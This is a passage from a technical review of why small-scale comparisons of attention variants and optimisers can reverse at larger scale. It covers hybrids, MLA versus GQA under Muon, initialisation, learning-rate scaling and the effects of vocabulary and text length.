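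The gains from individual improvements also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate benefits of each improvement over their LSTM baseline and got a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the improvements gained only a factor of 7.9. The gains from attention variants can overlap in the same way. In the models that Liu and colleagues trained, gating narrowed MLA's lead over GQA.

### Hybrids agree on loss but not on long texts

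Many recent models are hybrids that replace only some of their full-attention layers, in which a token can attend to all earlier ones. The replacement layers need less compute and are mainly of two types. Sliding-window layers attend only to the most recent tokens. Recurrent layers, which include linear attention, compress the earlier text into a fixed-size memory.

Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared seven designs in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*. One used full attention in every layer, as GQA with two key-value heads. The other six alternated this with layers that need less compute, using either attention limited to a window of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens or a recurrent design (Lightning Attention, Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet). The models had 71 to 217 million parameters and trained on sequences of 16,000 tokens, for a total of 100 to 1,000 tokens per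 non-embedding parameter.

For each design, the group fitted a scaling law to 18 results from the three smallest sizes and checked it on six results from the fourth size. They then used these laws to predict the loss of a 665-million-parameter model. The seven predicted curves almost coincide. To check the predictions, the group also trained two of the designs at that size, full attention and the 128-token window.

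One reason for the agreement is that the test texts were short. The median C4 document in the test set had 269 tokens, so more than half of the documents fit in a 512-token window. Ordinary loss on such texts is a weak measure of how well a model uses distant information.

To measure that, Qiao and colleagues used LongPPL, a perplexity that counts only the tokens for which distant text helps. To find those tokens, a reference model, Llama-3.1-8B, predicts each token once with the full text and once with only a nearby chunk. In the government reports they used, about 78 of 13,300 tokens (0.6%) qualified, so even a large difference on those tokens would barely move the average loss.

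LongPPL scores differed widely between designs after short training. The hybrid with the 2,048-token window did worst, even though its window was the largest. The gaps shrank as training continued, and all the hybrids approached full attention's score. An early ranking would therefore have reflected how quickly each design learns to use long texts, and would have been a poor guide to their final performance.

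In a smaller test in the same work, the LongPPL ranking of two designs reversed with more training data, at a fixed model size. The group trained the smallest Gated DeltaNet hybrid with and without a short convolution, a common add-on that mixes neighbouring tokens. At 100 tokens per parameter, the version with the convolution had the better LongPPL, 80.8 against 91.4. At 500 it was worse, 12.9 against 12.3, and it was still worse at 1,000. Its ordinary loss was slightly lower at every budget, so the ranking by loss did not change.

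Size and training length are harder to separate in the group's results on RULER, a benchmark that tests whether models can find and use information in long texts:

| Design | 217M parameters | 665M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 25.1 | 47.2 |
| 128-token window hybrid | 35.3 | 46.1 |
| The same hybrid without rotary embedding in its full-attention layers | 44.8 | 52.9 |

The ordinary hybrid led by ten points at the smaller size but trailed by one point at the larger size. However, both sizes trained on about 100 billion tokens, so the larger models saw only a fifth as many tokens per parameter, and a one-point deficit is small enough to be noise. The hybrid without rotary embedding led at both sizes, so how the model handles position mattered more for this benchmark than the window did.

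### Why the hybrids converge

Qiao and colleagues explain the convergence by showing that the hybrids rely almost entirely on their full-attention layers to use distant context. In trained hybrids, they limited one type of layer at a time to roughly the latest 2,048 tokens. LongPPL rose sharply when they limited the full-attention layers but hardly changed when they limited the more efficient layers, even recurrent ones that could in principle carry information from the whole text. Since all the hybrids contain the same full-attention layers, they develop similar abilities.

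The layers without full attention do affect how soon those abilities appear. A 2,048-token window already supplies most of what helps to predict the next token, so training does little to make the full-attention layers look further back. A 128-token window forces them to learn this earlier. The group found that the attention heads that retrieve distant information developed more slowly during training in the model with the largest window.

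These conclusions come from models below one billion parameters that trained on long texts from the start. Most developers train on short texts and extend the length later, which could change how quickly each design learns. The group also tuned the learning rate and batch size for full attention, then used the same values for every hybrid, so some of the early gaps may be due to this tuning.

### A hybrid that beats MLA at several sizes

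*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compares a hybrid design with MLA itself. The hybrid has three recurrent layers for every MLA layer. The recurrent layers use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a form of linear attention that learns a separate rate of forgetting for each dimension of its memory. The MLA layers have no rotary embedding, because the KDA layers already track the order of the tokens.

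The scaling experiments in *Kimi Linear* cover five model sizes, with 653 million to 1.7 billion parameters active per token. All the models are mixture-of-experts transformers trained on 39 to 128 billion tokens. The team tuned the pure MLA models separately at each size and then trained the hybrids with the same settings, so any bias from tuning should favour MLA. Even so, the fitted curves show the hybrid reaching the same loss with less compute. In a separate test with the smallest configuration and equal compute, the hybrid's validation perplexity was 5.65 against 5.77 for MLA, a loss gap of 0.021.

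The ladder covers less than a threefold range of sizes, which is too little to show a trend. In a larger comparison, the team trained both designs with 3 billion active and 48 billion total parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. The hybrid matched or beat MLA on all 14 short-text benchmarks and averaged 54.5 on a set of long-text tests, compared with 52.2 for MLA.

The hybrid's advantage on long text depends on how its MLA layers handle position. With rotary embedding in those layers, it averaged 51.8, slightly below pure MLA. Similarly, Qiao and colleagues found that removing rotary embedding from the full-attention layers improved RULER results more than any other change they reported. The comparison with pure MLA therefore doesn't isolate the effect of KDA, since the winning model differs from that baseline in more than its recurrent layers.

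A second hybrid in the same experiment, with Gated DeltaNet in place of KDA, ranked above or below MLA depending on the benchmark. It scored higher on eight of the 14 short-text benchmarks but averaged lower on long text, at 51.2 against MLA's 52.2.

Moonshot has since used the design in Kimi K3, a far larger model with 2.8 trillion parameters, released in 2026. SGLang, a model-serving software project, lists 69 KDA layers and 24 MLA layers in the model. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, Moonshot says that training was about 2.5 times as efficient as for its predecessor. That figure combines the effects of the attention design, a new way of connecting layers, a sparser mixture of experts and better data. Kimi K3 therefore shows that the hybrid works at this scale, but not how much the hybrid contributes or whether pure MLA would have done worse.

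### A reversal between 100 million and one billion parameters

The clearest reversal in this literature involves attention residuals, a new way of connecting layers used in Kimi K3. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the next layer reads that total. Attention residuals replace the total with a weighted average of all earlier layers' outputs. A learned query scores the outputs, and a softmax turns the scores into weights.

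The query chooses among layers rather than tokens, and the KV cache stays the same, so this is not key-value sharing. The case shows that a ranking can flip within the range of model sizes that developers use for cheap experiments.

In *Multi-Head Attention Residuals*, Luo, Cai and Hu (2026) trained models of about 100 million, 350 million and one billion parameters on two text datasets. The table shows the loss of single-query attention residuals minus that of the standard transformer, so negative numbers favour attention residuals.

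| Training text and settings | 100M | 350M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, each design at its best learning rate | −0.039 | +0.038 | +0.105 |
| FineWeb-Edu, average of three seeds at one learning rate | −0.043 | −0.005 | +0.093 |
| Filtered mix rich in science and code | −0.060 | −0.121 | −0.134 |

On FineWeb-Edu, single-query routing helps the smallest model but harms the largest. Seed noise can't explain this, because the new design was worse in all three paired runs at one billion parameters, by 0.04 to 0.16. On the other text, the same change helps at every size, and it helps larger models more.

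Those runs differed not only in their text but also in their starting queries, which were random for the FineWeb-Edu models and zero for the others. When Luo and colleagues started the queries at zero on FineWeb-Edu at one of the learning rates, the gap at one billion parameters fell from +0.082 to +0.018. The random starting values therefore caused most of the harm in that setting, but changing them to zero didn't reverse the ranking.

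The nesting argument also points to training. When a layer's query is zero, all the weights are equal, so its input is the plain average of the earlier outputs. This is the standard running total divided by a constant, which the normalisation that follows removes. A model with attention residuals can therefore copy any standard transformer of the same shape, so if it performs worse, the cause must be training.

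The larger models also got much less training for their size. The stated batch sizes and sequence lengths imply about 2.6 billion training tokens for the smallest model and about 0.66 billion for each of the other two, which is more than 20 tokens per parameter for the smallest and fewer than one for the largest. In a further test, Luo and colleagues trained for three times as long and still found single-query routing slightly behind at one billion parameters, but those models were trained on only about two tokens per parameter.

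The method is unlikely to fail at scale in general, because Kimi K3 uses a version of it that groups layers into blocks and attends over the blocks. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Moonshot's report on the model found that this improved validation loss. A developer who relied on the one-billion-parameter FineWeb-Edu runs would have rejected a method that works in a model more than a thousand times larger.

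Luo and colleagues offer an explanation that does involve size. A single query applies the same mixture of layers to every part of a token's vector, but the parts may need different mixtures. In their trained models, the estimated disagreement between parts rose steadily with size, to about two and a half times its level in the smallest model. Splitting the query into several heads, each with its own part of the vector, adds no parameters and gave a lower loss than the standard transformer at every size on both texts. This explanation is compatible with the evidence about starting values, since a single query could also be harder to train when the parts need different mixtures.

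### What separates stable pairs from unstable ones

Rankings may hold when one design is a more constrained version of the other, and become unreliable when the two use different mechanisms. Much of the evidence fits this hypothesis. MQA is MHA with tied heads, and their order held from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Convolutions and LSTMs have no direct way to look up an arbitrary earlier token, and both fell further behind attention as models grew. One plausible reason is that small models mostly learn patterns among nearby words, which every mechanism can capture, while larger models have already learned those patterns and gain more from distant text.

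But the hypothesis has counterexamples in both directions. Attention residuals contain the standard transformer as a special case, and the ranking still reversed. Kimi Linear replaces three quarters of its attention layers with a different mechanism, yet it stayed ahead of MLA at the sizes tested. Its remaining MLA layers can look up any earlier token, which may be why its results differ from those of the pure convolutional models.

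A more useful question is whether a restriction tightens as the model grows. In a larger model, a single routing query has to serve a wider vector, and MQA and an MLA latent of fixed size also become more restrictive. A recurrent memory of fixed size has to hold more when texts get longer. The MQA models that Athiwaratkun and colleagues trained still kept their rank, so a tightening restriction makes a reversal possible but doesn't guarantee one.

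GQA avoids the problem if its key-value heads grow in proportion to its query heads. If GQA and MHA still swap ranks as these models grow, the most likely causes are the parameters that the developer moved elsewhere and the training recipe.

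## How the optimiser, initialisation and learning rate change a ranking

Changing the training recipe can reverse the ranking of two attention variants. The recipe affects how far a variant's final loss is above the lowest loss it can reach, but not that lowest loss itself. This gap can change more for one variant than for the other.

When Zhipu AI trained models with the Muon optimiser, its MLA model did worse than its GQA model until the company changed how Muon updates the attention heads.

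### MLA and GQA under the Muon optimiser

The comparison appears in *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a 744-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that Zhipu built with Tsinghua University. GQA-8 cached 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, and MLA cached 576. The table shows percentage scores on all seven benchmarks, with a simple average added.

| Benchmark | GQA-8 | MLA | MLA with Muon Split | MLA-256 with Muon Split |
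|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 77.3 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 77.4 |
| MMLU | 61.2 | 61.5 | 62.5 | 62.0 |
| C-Eval | 60.0 | 59.7 | 62.1 | 59.9 |
| RACE | 79.6 | 77.8 | 79.9 | 79.6 |
| BBH | 53.3 | 48.9 | 51.8 | 51.3 |
| GSM8K | 47.6 | 46.2 | 45.0 | 47.5 |
| HumanEval | 38.5 | 33.5 | 36.7 | 36.6 |
| Average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 59.4 | 59.2 |

With the original Muon recipe, MLA matched GQA-8 on common sense (HellaSwag) and knowledge (MMLU and C-Eval), but trailed it by 4.4 points on hard reasoning tasks (BBH) and 5.0 on programming (HumanEval). Muon Split, which treats each head's matrices separately, closed most of both gaps.

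Muon Split cut MLA's average deficit against GQA-8 from 1.8 points to 0.2, so Zhipu's conclusion that it lets MLA match GQA-8 is nearly true on average. MLA with Muon Split leads on the four benchmarks for common sense, knowledge and reading, but trails by 1.5 points on BBH (reasoning), 2.6 on GSM8K (mathematics) and 1.8 on HumanEval (code). Its GSM8K score is also lower than without Muon Split.

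These remaining deficits may be noise. The 1.8 points on HumanEval are about three of its 164 problems. If we treat the two models' results as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points on HumanEval, 1.9 on GSM8K and 0.9 on BBH. By that measure, only the BBH deficit was clear before the split, and none is clear after it.

The table has no GQA-8 model with Muon Split, so MLA received a round of tuning that the baseline did not. It also has no models trained with AdamW, the usual optimiser, so it can't show that Muon caused MLA's original deficit. The best evidence that Muon did is that MLA beat GQA in Liu and colleagues' 2.9-billion-parameter models, which were trained with AdamW. Zhipu doesn't give the size of the models in the table or the number of training tokens.

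### What Muon does to a weight matrix

AdamW adjusts every weight separately. It divides the running average of a weight's gradient by the typical size of that gradient, so each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step. Muon works on whole matrices instead:

1. It keeps a running average M of the matrix's gradient.
2. It treats M as a product UΣVᵀ, the singular value decomposition. The numbers in Σ, called singular values, measure how strongly M acts along each of its independent directions.
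3. It sets every non-zero singular value to one, which leaves O = UVᵀ. This is the orthogonalisation step.
4. It updates the weights by W ← W − ηO, where η is the learning rate.

Muon approximates the third step with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. As a result, directions with a weak gradient get as large a step as directions with a strong one.

Attention software usually stacks the matrices of all heads into one matrix, which Muon orthogonalises as a whole. Suppose two heads have one row each, with gradients (3, 0) and (4, 0). Both gradients lie along the same input direction, so the stacked matrix has a single non-zero singular value, 5. Orthogonalising it gives the updates (0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0), which are proportional to the gradients and have a combined norm of 1. If the first gradient were (0.3, 0), that head's update would be only about 0.07. Orthogonalising each head separately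 would give both heads an update of 1 in either case.

Muon Split applies Muon separately to each head's part of the up-projection matrices that produce MLA's queries, keys and values. *GLM-5* reports that this lets the weights of different heads change at different scales, and that attention scores stayed stable during pre-training without the clipping that some developers use to limit them.

### When splitting the heads helps

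Separate updates are not always better, because they also make the total step larger. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Grouping Attention Heads Accelerates Muon Optimization*, derive a condition under which splitting guarantees a larger improvement from a single step:

Σᵢ ‖Gᵢ‖* − ‖G‖* > (βη/2) · (Σᵢ rᵢ − r)

G is the gradient of the stacked matrix, and Gᵢ is the part for head or group i. The norm ‖·‖* is the sum of the singular values, r and rᵢ are the ranks of G and Gᵢ, and β is a limit on how sharply the loss curves. The left side is the gain from splitting, and the right side is the penalty. In the example with gradients (3, 0) and (4, 0), the gain is 7 − 5 = 2 and the penalty is βη/2, so splitting helps if the learning rate η is small enough.

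Zhang and colleagues compared separate optimiser updates for each attention head with full-matrix updates on GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters. The per-head updates reduced the loss faster early in training, but the full-matrix updates finished with a lower loss, 3.2780 against 3.2799. Updating the queries and keys in random groups of six heads did best, at 3.2722. The final losses differ by only a few thousandths, but anyone who stopped the runs early would have wrongly ranked per-head updates above full-matrix updates.

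The shape of MLA's matrices may explain why splitting every head helped Zhipu's model but not GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 Small, the stacked key matrix is square (768 by 768), so every row can use a different input direction. The heads' ranks then add up to the rank of the whole matrix, and in theory splitting does no harm.

MLA's heads have to overlap. With 64 heads of width 128 and a 512-dimensional latent, the stacked key up-projection has 8,192 rows but only 512 columns, so its rank is at most 512, while the ranks of the separate heads can add up to 8,192. The key matrix of a GQA-8 model of width 6,144 has 1,024 rows and 6,144 columns, so its groups don't need to overlap. Both sides of the condition can therefore be much larger for MLA, and the choice between full and split updates should matter more for MLA than for GQA's keys and values.

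This reasoning extends the condition to a design that Zhang and colleagues did not test. A Muon implementation that rescales each update according to the matrix's shape could also remove much of the difference in step size, but the heads would still compete for the same directions.

The same effect could have influenced the ladder that Meng and Pan trained with Muon. Their GQLA variant shares up-projections among groups of heads, which makes the stacked matrices shorter and reduces the overlap. Part of GQLA's small gap to MLA may therefore depend on the optimiser.

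### A variance mismatch inside MLA

MLA's two kinds of key can also be badly mismatched in scale at the start of training. Suppose every initial weight is drawn at random with mean zero and variance σ², and normalisation gives each number in the token's vector a mean square of about one.

The rotary key multiplies the full vector of width D by a weight matrix. Each of its numbers is therefore a sum of D random terms and has variance Dσ². The rotation that adds the position doesn't change this. The other part of the key comes from the latent c(j), which has 512 numbers and which DeepSeek's design normalises again. Each number in this part is a sum of 512 random terms, with variance 512σ². The ratio is

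Var(rotary key) / Var(latent key) = D/512

With the usual 128 latent and 64 rotary dimensions per head, the rotary part of the attention score has D/1,024 times the variance of the latent part at initialisation.

| Model width D | Ratio of key variances | Ratio of score variances |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 4 | 2 |
| 3,072 | 6 | 3 |
| 6,144 | 12 | 6 |
| 7,168 | 14 | 7 |

The mismatch grows because the latent dimension usually stays at 512 as models get wider. MLA could therefore do worse relative to other variants at larger sizes because of its initialisation, even if the lowest loss it can reach stayed competitive.

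The Chinese company Meituan proposes a correction in *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), which describes a model with 560 billion parameters. The correction multiplies the latent by √(D/512), which raises the variance of the latent key to Dσ². It also multiplies the latent used for the queries by √(D/d_q), where d_q is that latent's width. LongCat-Flash has a D of 6,144 and a d_q of 1,536, so the factors are about 3.5 and 2. Meituan considers mismatches of this kind a key reason why designs that do well in small models can do badly in large ones. The correction lowered the loss in Meituan's test on a mixture-of-experts model with 1 billion active parameters, but the report shows this only as a curve.

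Liu and colleagues measured the effect at 2.9 billion parameters on MLA, GLA-2 and their own MLRA-2. The mismatch is larger in GLA-2 and MLRA-2 because each head, or each branch of a head, reads only part of the latent.

| Variant | Key variance ratio | FineWeb-Edu perplexity, before and after | Change in loss | Average perplexity on seven texts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLA | 6 | 9.307, 9.284 | −0.002 | 13.779, 13.727 |
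| GLA-2 | 12 | 9.305, 9.249 | −0.006 | 13.827, 13.779 |
| MLRA-2 | 24 | 9.304, 9.242 | −0.007 | 13.808, 13.804 |

On FineWeb-Edu, the three variants were tied before the correction, and MLA was slightly behind the other two after it. On the seven-text average, GLA-2 and MLRA-2 swapped places. All these gaps are small enough that they could be noise, but the improvement on FineWeb-Edu increases with the size of the mismatch, as the derivation suggests.

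This improvement for MLA is small compared with its lead of 0.015 over GQA. The mismatch would be more than twice as large in a model of width 7,168, so the effect could be bigger.

The correction doesn't change what MLA can express, because a model could learn the same factor in its up-projection weights. The mismatch depends on giving every matrix the same starting variance, σ². If a developer instead sets each matrix's starting variance to one divided by its number of inputs, both parts of the key start with variance one. Two groups could therefore both report training standard MLA when only one had the mismatch.

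### How starting values reorder the variants

Another choice of starting values had a much larger effect in the same experiments. Liu and colleagues trained nine variants twice, once with random starting values in the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward layers and once with zeros. Switching from random values to zeros moved tensor product attention (TPA), whose inventors use zeros, from last place to sixth on the seven-text average. The table shows how much starting from zeros lowered the loss on FineWeb-Edu for five of the variants.

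| Variant | Perplexity, random start | Perplexity, zero start | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHA | 9.571 | 9.434 | 0.014 |
| GQA | 9.571 | 9.427 | 0.015 |
| MLA | 9.490 | 9.284 | 0.022 |
| GLA-2 | 9.510 | 9.249 | 0.028 |
| TPA | 9.682 | 9.333 | 0.037 |

Using zeros instead of random starting values reversed the ranking of TPA and GQA. TPA's loss was 0.012 higher than GQA's with random values and 0.010 lower with zeros. The same change increased MLA's lead over GQA from 0.008 to 0.015.

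The variants that build their keys and values from compressed or factored parts gained the most from zero initialisation. Their usual starting values may have been worse, in which case the zeros made the comparison fairer. But all the models used the same peak learning rate, so the zeros may have helped some variants by making that rate suit them better.

### Why the best learning rate changes with width

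A learning rate that works in a narrow model is usually too high for a wide one. Consider one output of a weight matrix, y = Σₘ Wₘxₘ, where m runs over D inputs of typical size one. AdamW moves each weight by about η. The moves tend to line up with the inputs, so their effects add up rather than cancel:

Δy ≈ η · Σₘ |xₘ| ≈ ηD

Doubling the width therefore doubles the change in the output at each step. The learning rate has to be proportional to 1/D to keep that change constant.

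Yang and Hu's maximal update parametrisation (muP) builds this rule into the model. Developers can then find the best learning rate in a narrow model and reuse it in a wide one. muP mainly works by setting each matrix's learning rate in inverse proportion to the matrix's number of inputs. The full version also changes some starting values and divides attention scores by the head width d instead of √d.

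Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, tested muP in transformers of several sizes. muP kept the best learning rate the same as models grew, but it did not lower the loss or make the models less sensitive to a wrong learning rate. It accounts only for changes in width, so developers may still have to tune again when they make a model deeper or change the batch size.

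Meituan used related rules for LongCat-Flash. It searched for the best settings in a model of width 768 and transferred them to a model eight times as wide, at 6,144. For the matrices inside the network, it divided both the learning rate and the variance of the starting values by eight. Depth and batch size stayed the same.

These rules treat MLA differently from the older variants. In MHA, GQA and MQA, the query, key and value matrices all take the full token vector as input, so their learning rates should fall together as the model widens. MLA's key and value up-projections take a latent of 512 numbers as input, whatever the model's width. In a model of width 7,168, the muP rule would give them 14 times the learning rate of a matrix that takes the full vector. If a developer uses a single learning rate and lowers it for wider models, the rate for MLA's up-projections will fall further and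 further below the one the rule gives.

Meituan's variance correction offsets part of this by multiplying the latent by √14, which makes each update change the keys about 3.7 times as much. This argument comes from the scaling rule and not from a measurement, so it is unknown how much the remaining part affects MLA's loss.

### Instabilities that appear only at larger sizes

Training can also fail if the learning rate is too high. Before 2023, several teams had reported failures in large models that they hadn't seen in small models with the same settings. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced two of these failures in small models by training them at high learning rates.

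In one of the two training instabilities, the attention scores grew until each head put nearly all its weight on a single token. Larger models failed this way at lower learning rates. Normalising the queries and keys before taking their dot product fixed the problem, and a model with 1.2 billion parameters could then train at a learning rate of 0.3. In the other instability, the scores from which the model computes its next-token probabilities drifted towards very negative numbers. A small penalty in the training loss prevented this.

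The group also used the growth of attention scores in smaller models to predict that a larger one would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01. They then trained the larger model and confirmed the prediction.

This kind of failure could produce a false crossover between attention variants. If two variants share a learning rate and one variant's attention scores grow faster, that variant will reach the limit at a smaller model size. Its loss would then suddenly get worse, although a lower learning rate or a normalisation layer might restore its rank.

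Keys are harder to normalise in MLA because normalising each rebuilt key would prevent absorption, the rearrangement that lets the model work directly on the cached latents. A method that stabilises MHA or GQA may therefore not work for MLA, so the stable scores that Zhipu reports with Muon Split are more valuable.

Wortsman and colleagues also found that gradients shrink as models grow. AdamW divides each update by the gradient's typical size plus a small constant, so the default constant of 10⁻⁸ can become too large and make the updates too small. Meituan later followed this up in models with 390,000 to 400 million parameters and saw the loss worsen rapidly once the constant came close to the size of the gradients. It used 10⁻¹⁶ for LongCat-Flash.

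### What a borrowed learning rate does to a comparison

Researchers often train a new variant with settings chosen for the baseline. Let L(v, η) be the loss of variant v at learning rate η, and let η_v be the best learning rate for that variant. If both models use the same rate η, then

measured gap = tuned gap + [L(new, η) − L(new, η_new)] − [L(base, η) − L(base, η_base)]

Each bracket is the extra loss from training a model at η instead of its best learning rate, so neither can be negative. If η is the baseline's best rate, the baseline's bracket is zero, and any bias in the comparison is against the new variant. *Kimi Linear* compared hybrids with MLA this way.

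If the learning rate comes from an old recipe that suits neither model, the comparison can be biased towards either one. The new variant will look better than it should if the rate hurts the baseline more.

Tuning errors can easily have a larger effect than the gaps between attention variants. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) took a GPT-3 recipe that many researchers had used as a baseline for models of about 100 million parameters, and made training nearly twice as fast by tuning only the learning rate. In another of their small models, a longer warm-up (the initial period in which the learning rate rises) lowered the loss by 0.016, and a smaller batch lowered it by another 0.019. Each reduction is larger than MLA's lead over GQA at 2.9 billion parameters, which was measured in models that also followed a GPT-3 recipe, with one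 learning rate for every variant.

Implementation details can have similar effects. For *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang and colleagues re-implemented many published changes to the transformer in a single codebase and found that most brought no meaningful improvement. The changes that helped were mostly either minor or first developed in that same codebase, which led the group to suspect that many reported gains depend on the original implementation.

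### Optimisers whose lead shrinks with scale

Research on optimisers has had the same problem as research on attention variants. Papers had claimed that several new optimisers train language models up to twice as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They measured each alternative's speed-up as the number of tokens AdamW needed to reach a given loss, divided by the number the alternative needed.

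After tuning, no optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The speedup from the best ones, including Muon, fell from about 1.4 times in the smallest models to 1.1 times in the largest. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that AdamW would slightly beat Muon for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

The order of the optimisers also depended on how they were trained:

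- **Learning rate:** Doubling the best learning rate for Soap, another of the new optimisers, wiped out its lead over a rival called Mars.
- **Other settings:** The best weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, was about 0.6 for the optimiser Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. Giving both the same value would have favoured one of them.
- **Training length:** Muon did best in shorter runs, but Soap and another optimiser, Kron, overtook it when the models trained on about 160 tokens per parameter.
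- **Batch size:** A separate benchmark by Semenov and colleagues ranked Mars above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of this disagreement to the much smaller batches in that study.

Model size may not have caused Muon's lead to shrink. At 1.2 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues predicted the best settings from their smaller models. They checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW, whose predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best. If the predicted settings were less accurate for Muon, its speed-up would have seemed to shrink. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) argues that optimisers like Muon keep their advantage when developers transfer the settings properly.

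A scaling ladder for attention variants can mislead in the same way if its settings suit one variant less and less as models grow. In Zadouri and colleagues' larger models, MLA lost its lead over GQA-4. This could be a real effect of scale, or the learning rate could have become too low for MLA's up-projections as the models widened. To find out, researchers would have to tune the learning rate for both variants at the largest size, where the search takes the most compute.

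## How small models and short training runs mislead

Small models have fewer heads and narrower layers than large ones, their vocabulary takes up a larger share of their parameters, and they usually train on shorter texts and for less time. Tuning cannot remove these differences, which can reverse a ranking of attention variants or create a trend across sizes that has little to do with scale. The direction of the bias is often predictable, and a check that takes fairly little compute will usually reveal it.

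### One name for different amounts of compression

MQA shares each key and value among 8 query heads in a model with 8 heads, and among 64 in a model with 64. GQA-8 is identical to MHA in the 8-head model, but in the 64-head model it shares each key and value among 8 query heads. In a comparison that scales from 8 heads to 64, the losses of GQA-8 and MHA therefore differ only by seed noise at the smallest size, and any gap that appears at larger sizes could come entirely from the heavier sharing.

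Sharing a fixed number of key-value heads looks less harmful in a small model than it will be in a large one. Keeping the ratio of query heads to key-value heads constant avoids this problem for GQA, but not for MQA, because a model with 8 query heads can't have 64 of them share one key-value head. The best check is to train one of the larger models with several different numbers of groups. If its loss changes a lot with the ratio, part of any trend across model sizes is also due to the ratio.

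In *Low-Rank Key Value Attention*, O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues (2026) trained a ladder in which the labels shift in this way. They compared their own new variant with the four standard ones on educational web text. They replaced only the attention layers, so MQA and GQA had fewer parameters than MHA. A positive gap in the table means the variant predicted worse than MHA.

| Size | MQA sharing | MQA gap | GQA sharing | GQA gap | MLA latent, share of width | MLA gap |
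|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128M | 6 to 1 | +0.026 | 2 to 1 | +0.015 | 1/6 | −0.002 |
| 1.2B | 12 to 1 | +0.043 | 3 to 1 | +0.006 | 1/6 | +0.034 |
| 2.5B | 18 to 1 | +0.019 | 3 to 1 | +0.008 | 1/6 | +0.003 |
| 6.3B | 32 to 1 | −0.015 | 16 to 1 | +0.035 | 1/4 | +0.058 |

GQA's gap more than quadrupled between the two largest sizes, but its sharing ratio also rose from 3:1 to 16:1. Readers who compare results only by the name "GQA" would miss this change and conclude that GQA gets worse with scale. More sharing can't be the whole explanation, because MQA shared even more in the largest models and still had a lower loss than both GQA and MHA. By the nesting argument, MQA's lead must come from better training or luck. Tighter compression doesn't explain MLA's large deficit at 6.3 billion parameters either, since its latent was wider relative to the model than at the smaller sizes.

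A latent of fixed width causes the same problem for MLA. In a model of width 512, a 512-number latent compresses nothing, because the down-projection is a square matrix and the keys and values can depend on every direction of the token's vector. At DeepSeek-V3's width of 7,168, the keys and values can depend on at most 512 directions, or 7% (the short rotary key adds a few more for the scores). MLA's memory saving over MHA also grows, from 44% in the narrow model (four heads of width 128) to 98% in DeepSeek-V3 (128 heads).

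A very narrow model therefore makes MLA's loss look too good and understates its memory saving. It also hides the variance mismatch between MLA's two kinds of key, because the mismatch disappears when the latent is as wide as the model. To check for these effects, a developer can shrink the latent along with the model, for instance to about 146 numbers at a width of 2,048, the same fraction as in DeepSeek-V3. In O'Neill and colleagues' smallest models, tripling the latent's width from 128 to 384 numbers lowered the loss only slightly, from 2.901 to 2.894.

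### Half the model can be vocabulary

A language model has an embedding table with one vector for each entry in its vocabulary. Many small models have tied embeddings, which means they use the same table to read tokens in and to predict the next one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a width of 512, the table has 25.6 million parameters. A standard transformer layer of width D has about 12D² parameters, so eight layers add 25.2 million, and the embeddings make up about half of the model. With 64 layers of width 8,192, the same vocabulary would account for 0.8% of the parameters.

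The share of a model's parameters that sits in its layers affects how large a variant's handicap appears. Suppose MQA needs 10% more layer parameters to match MHA at every size. If layers hold half of the small model's parameters and nearly all of the large one's, the extra parameters are 5% of the total in the small model and about 10% in the large one. On a plot of loss against total parameters, the handicap would appear to double with scale, even though it is constant as a share of layer parameters.

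The embeddings can also distort a comparison at equal parameter count. Replacing 8-head MHA with MQA in the small model frees 3.7 million parameters. If the researcher uses them to widen the whole model from 512 to about 539, the embedding table grows too and takes up 1.4 million of them. The two models then have the same total, but the MQA model has 5% fewer parameters in its layers, which biases the comparison against MQA. Widening only the feed-forward layers avoids this because the embedding table stays the same size.

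*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a public platform for testing new architectures, measures a model's size by its training operations per token. That count includes the arithmetic of attention, which grows with the length of the text and which a parameter count leaves out. It also includes multiplying by the embedding table, which the model does to predict the next token. To check whether vocabulary is distorting a trend, a researcher therefore has to count the parameters in the layers separately.

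Published size labels are not reliable enough for comparing rankings across model sizes. O'Neill and colleagues list the same width and the same numbers of layers and heads for their 512M and 1.2B models. The usual formula gives about 0.68 billion parameters for the layers of either model.

### Short texts barely use the cache

A model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens never has to search more than 2,047 earlier tokens during training. In use, it may have to find one token among 100,000. To give half its weight to one token when n others all have the same score, a head must score that token ln n higher than the others, which is 7.6 for 2,000 others and 11.5 for 100,000. Heads that share keys are less able to produce such margins for different purposes, so the harm from compression should be easier to see in long texts.

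A model's recall can get much worse with little change in its average loss. Only 0.6% of the tokens in Qiao and colleagues' test texts are distance-dependent, so a rise of 1.0 in the loss on those tokens would raise the average by only 0.006. Tests on short texts are therefore biased in favour of the variants that compress most.

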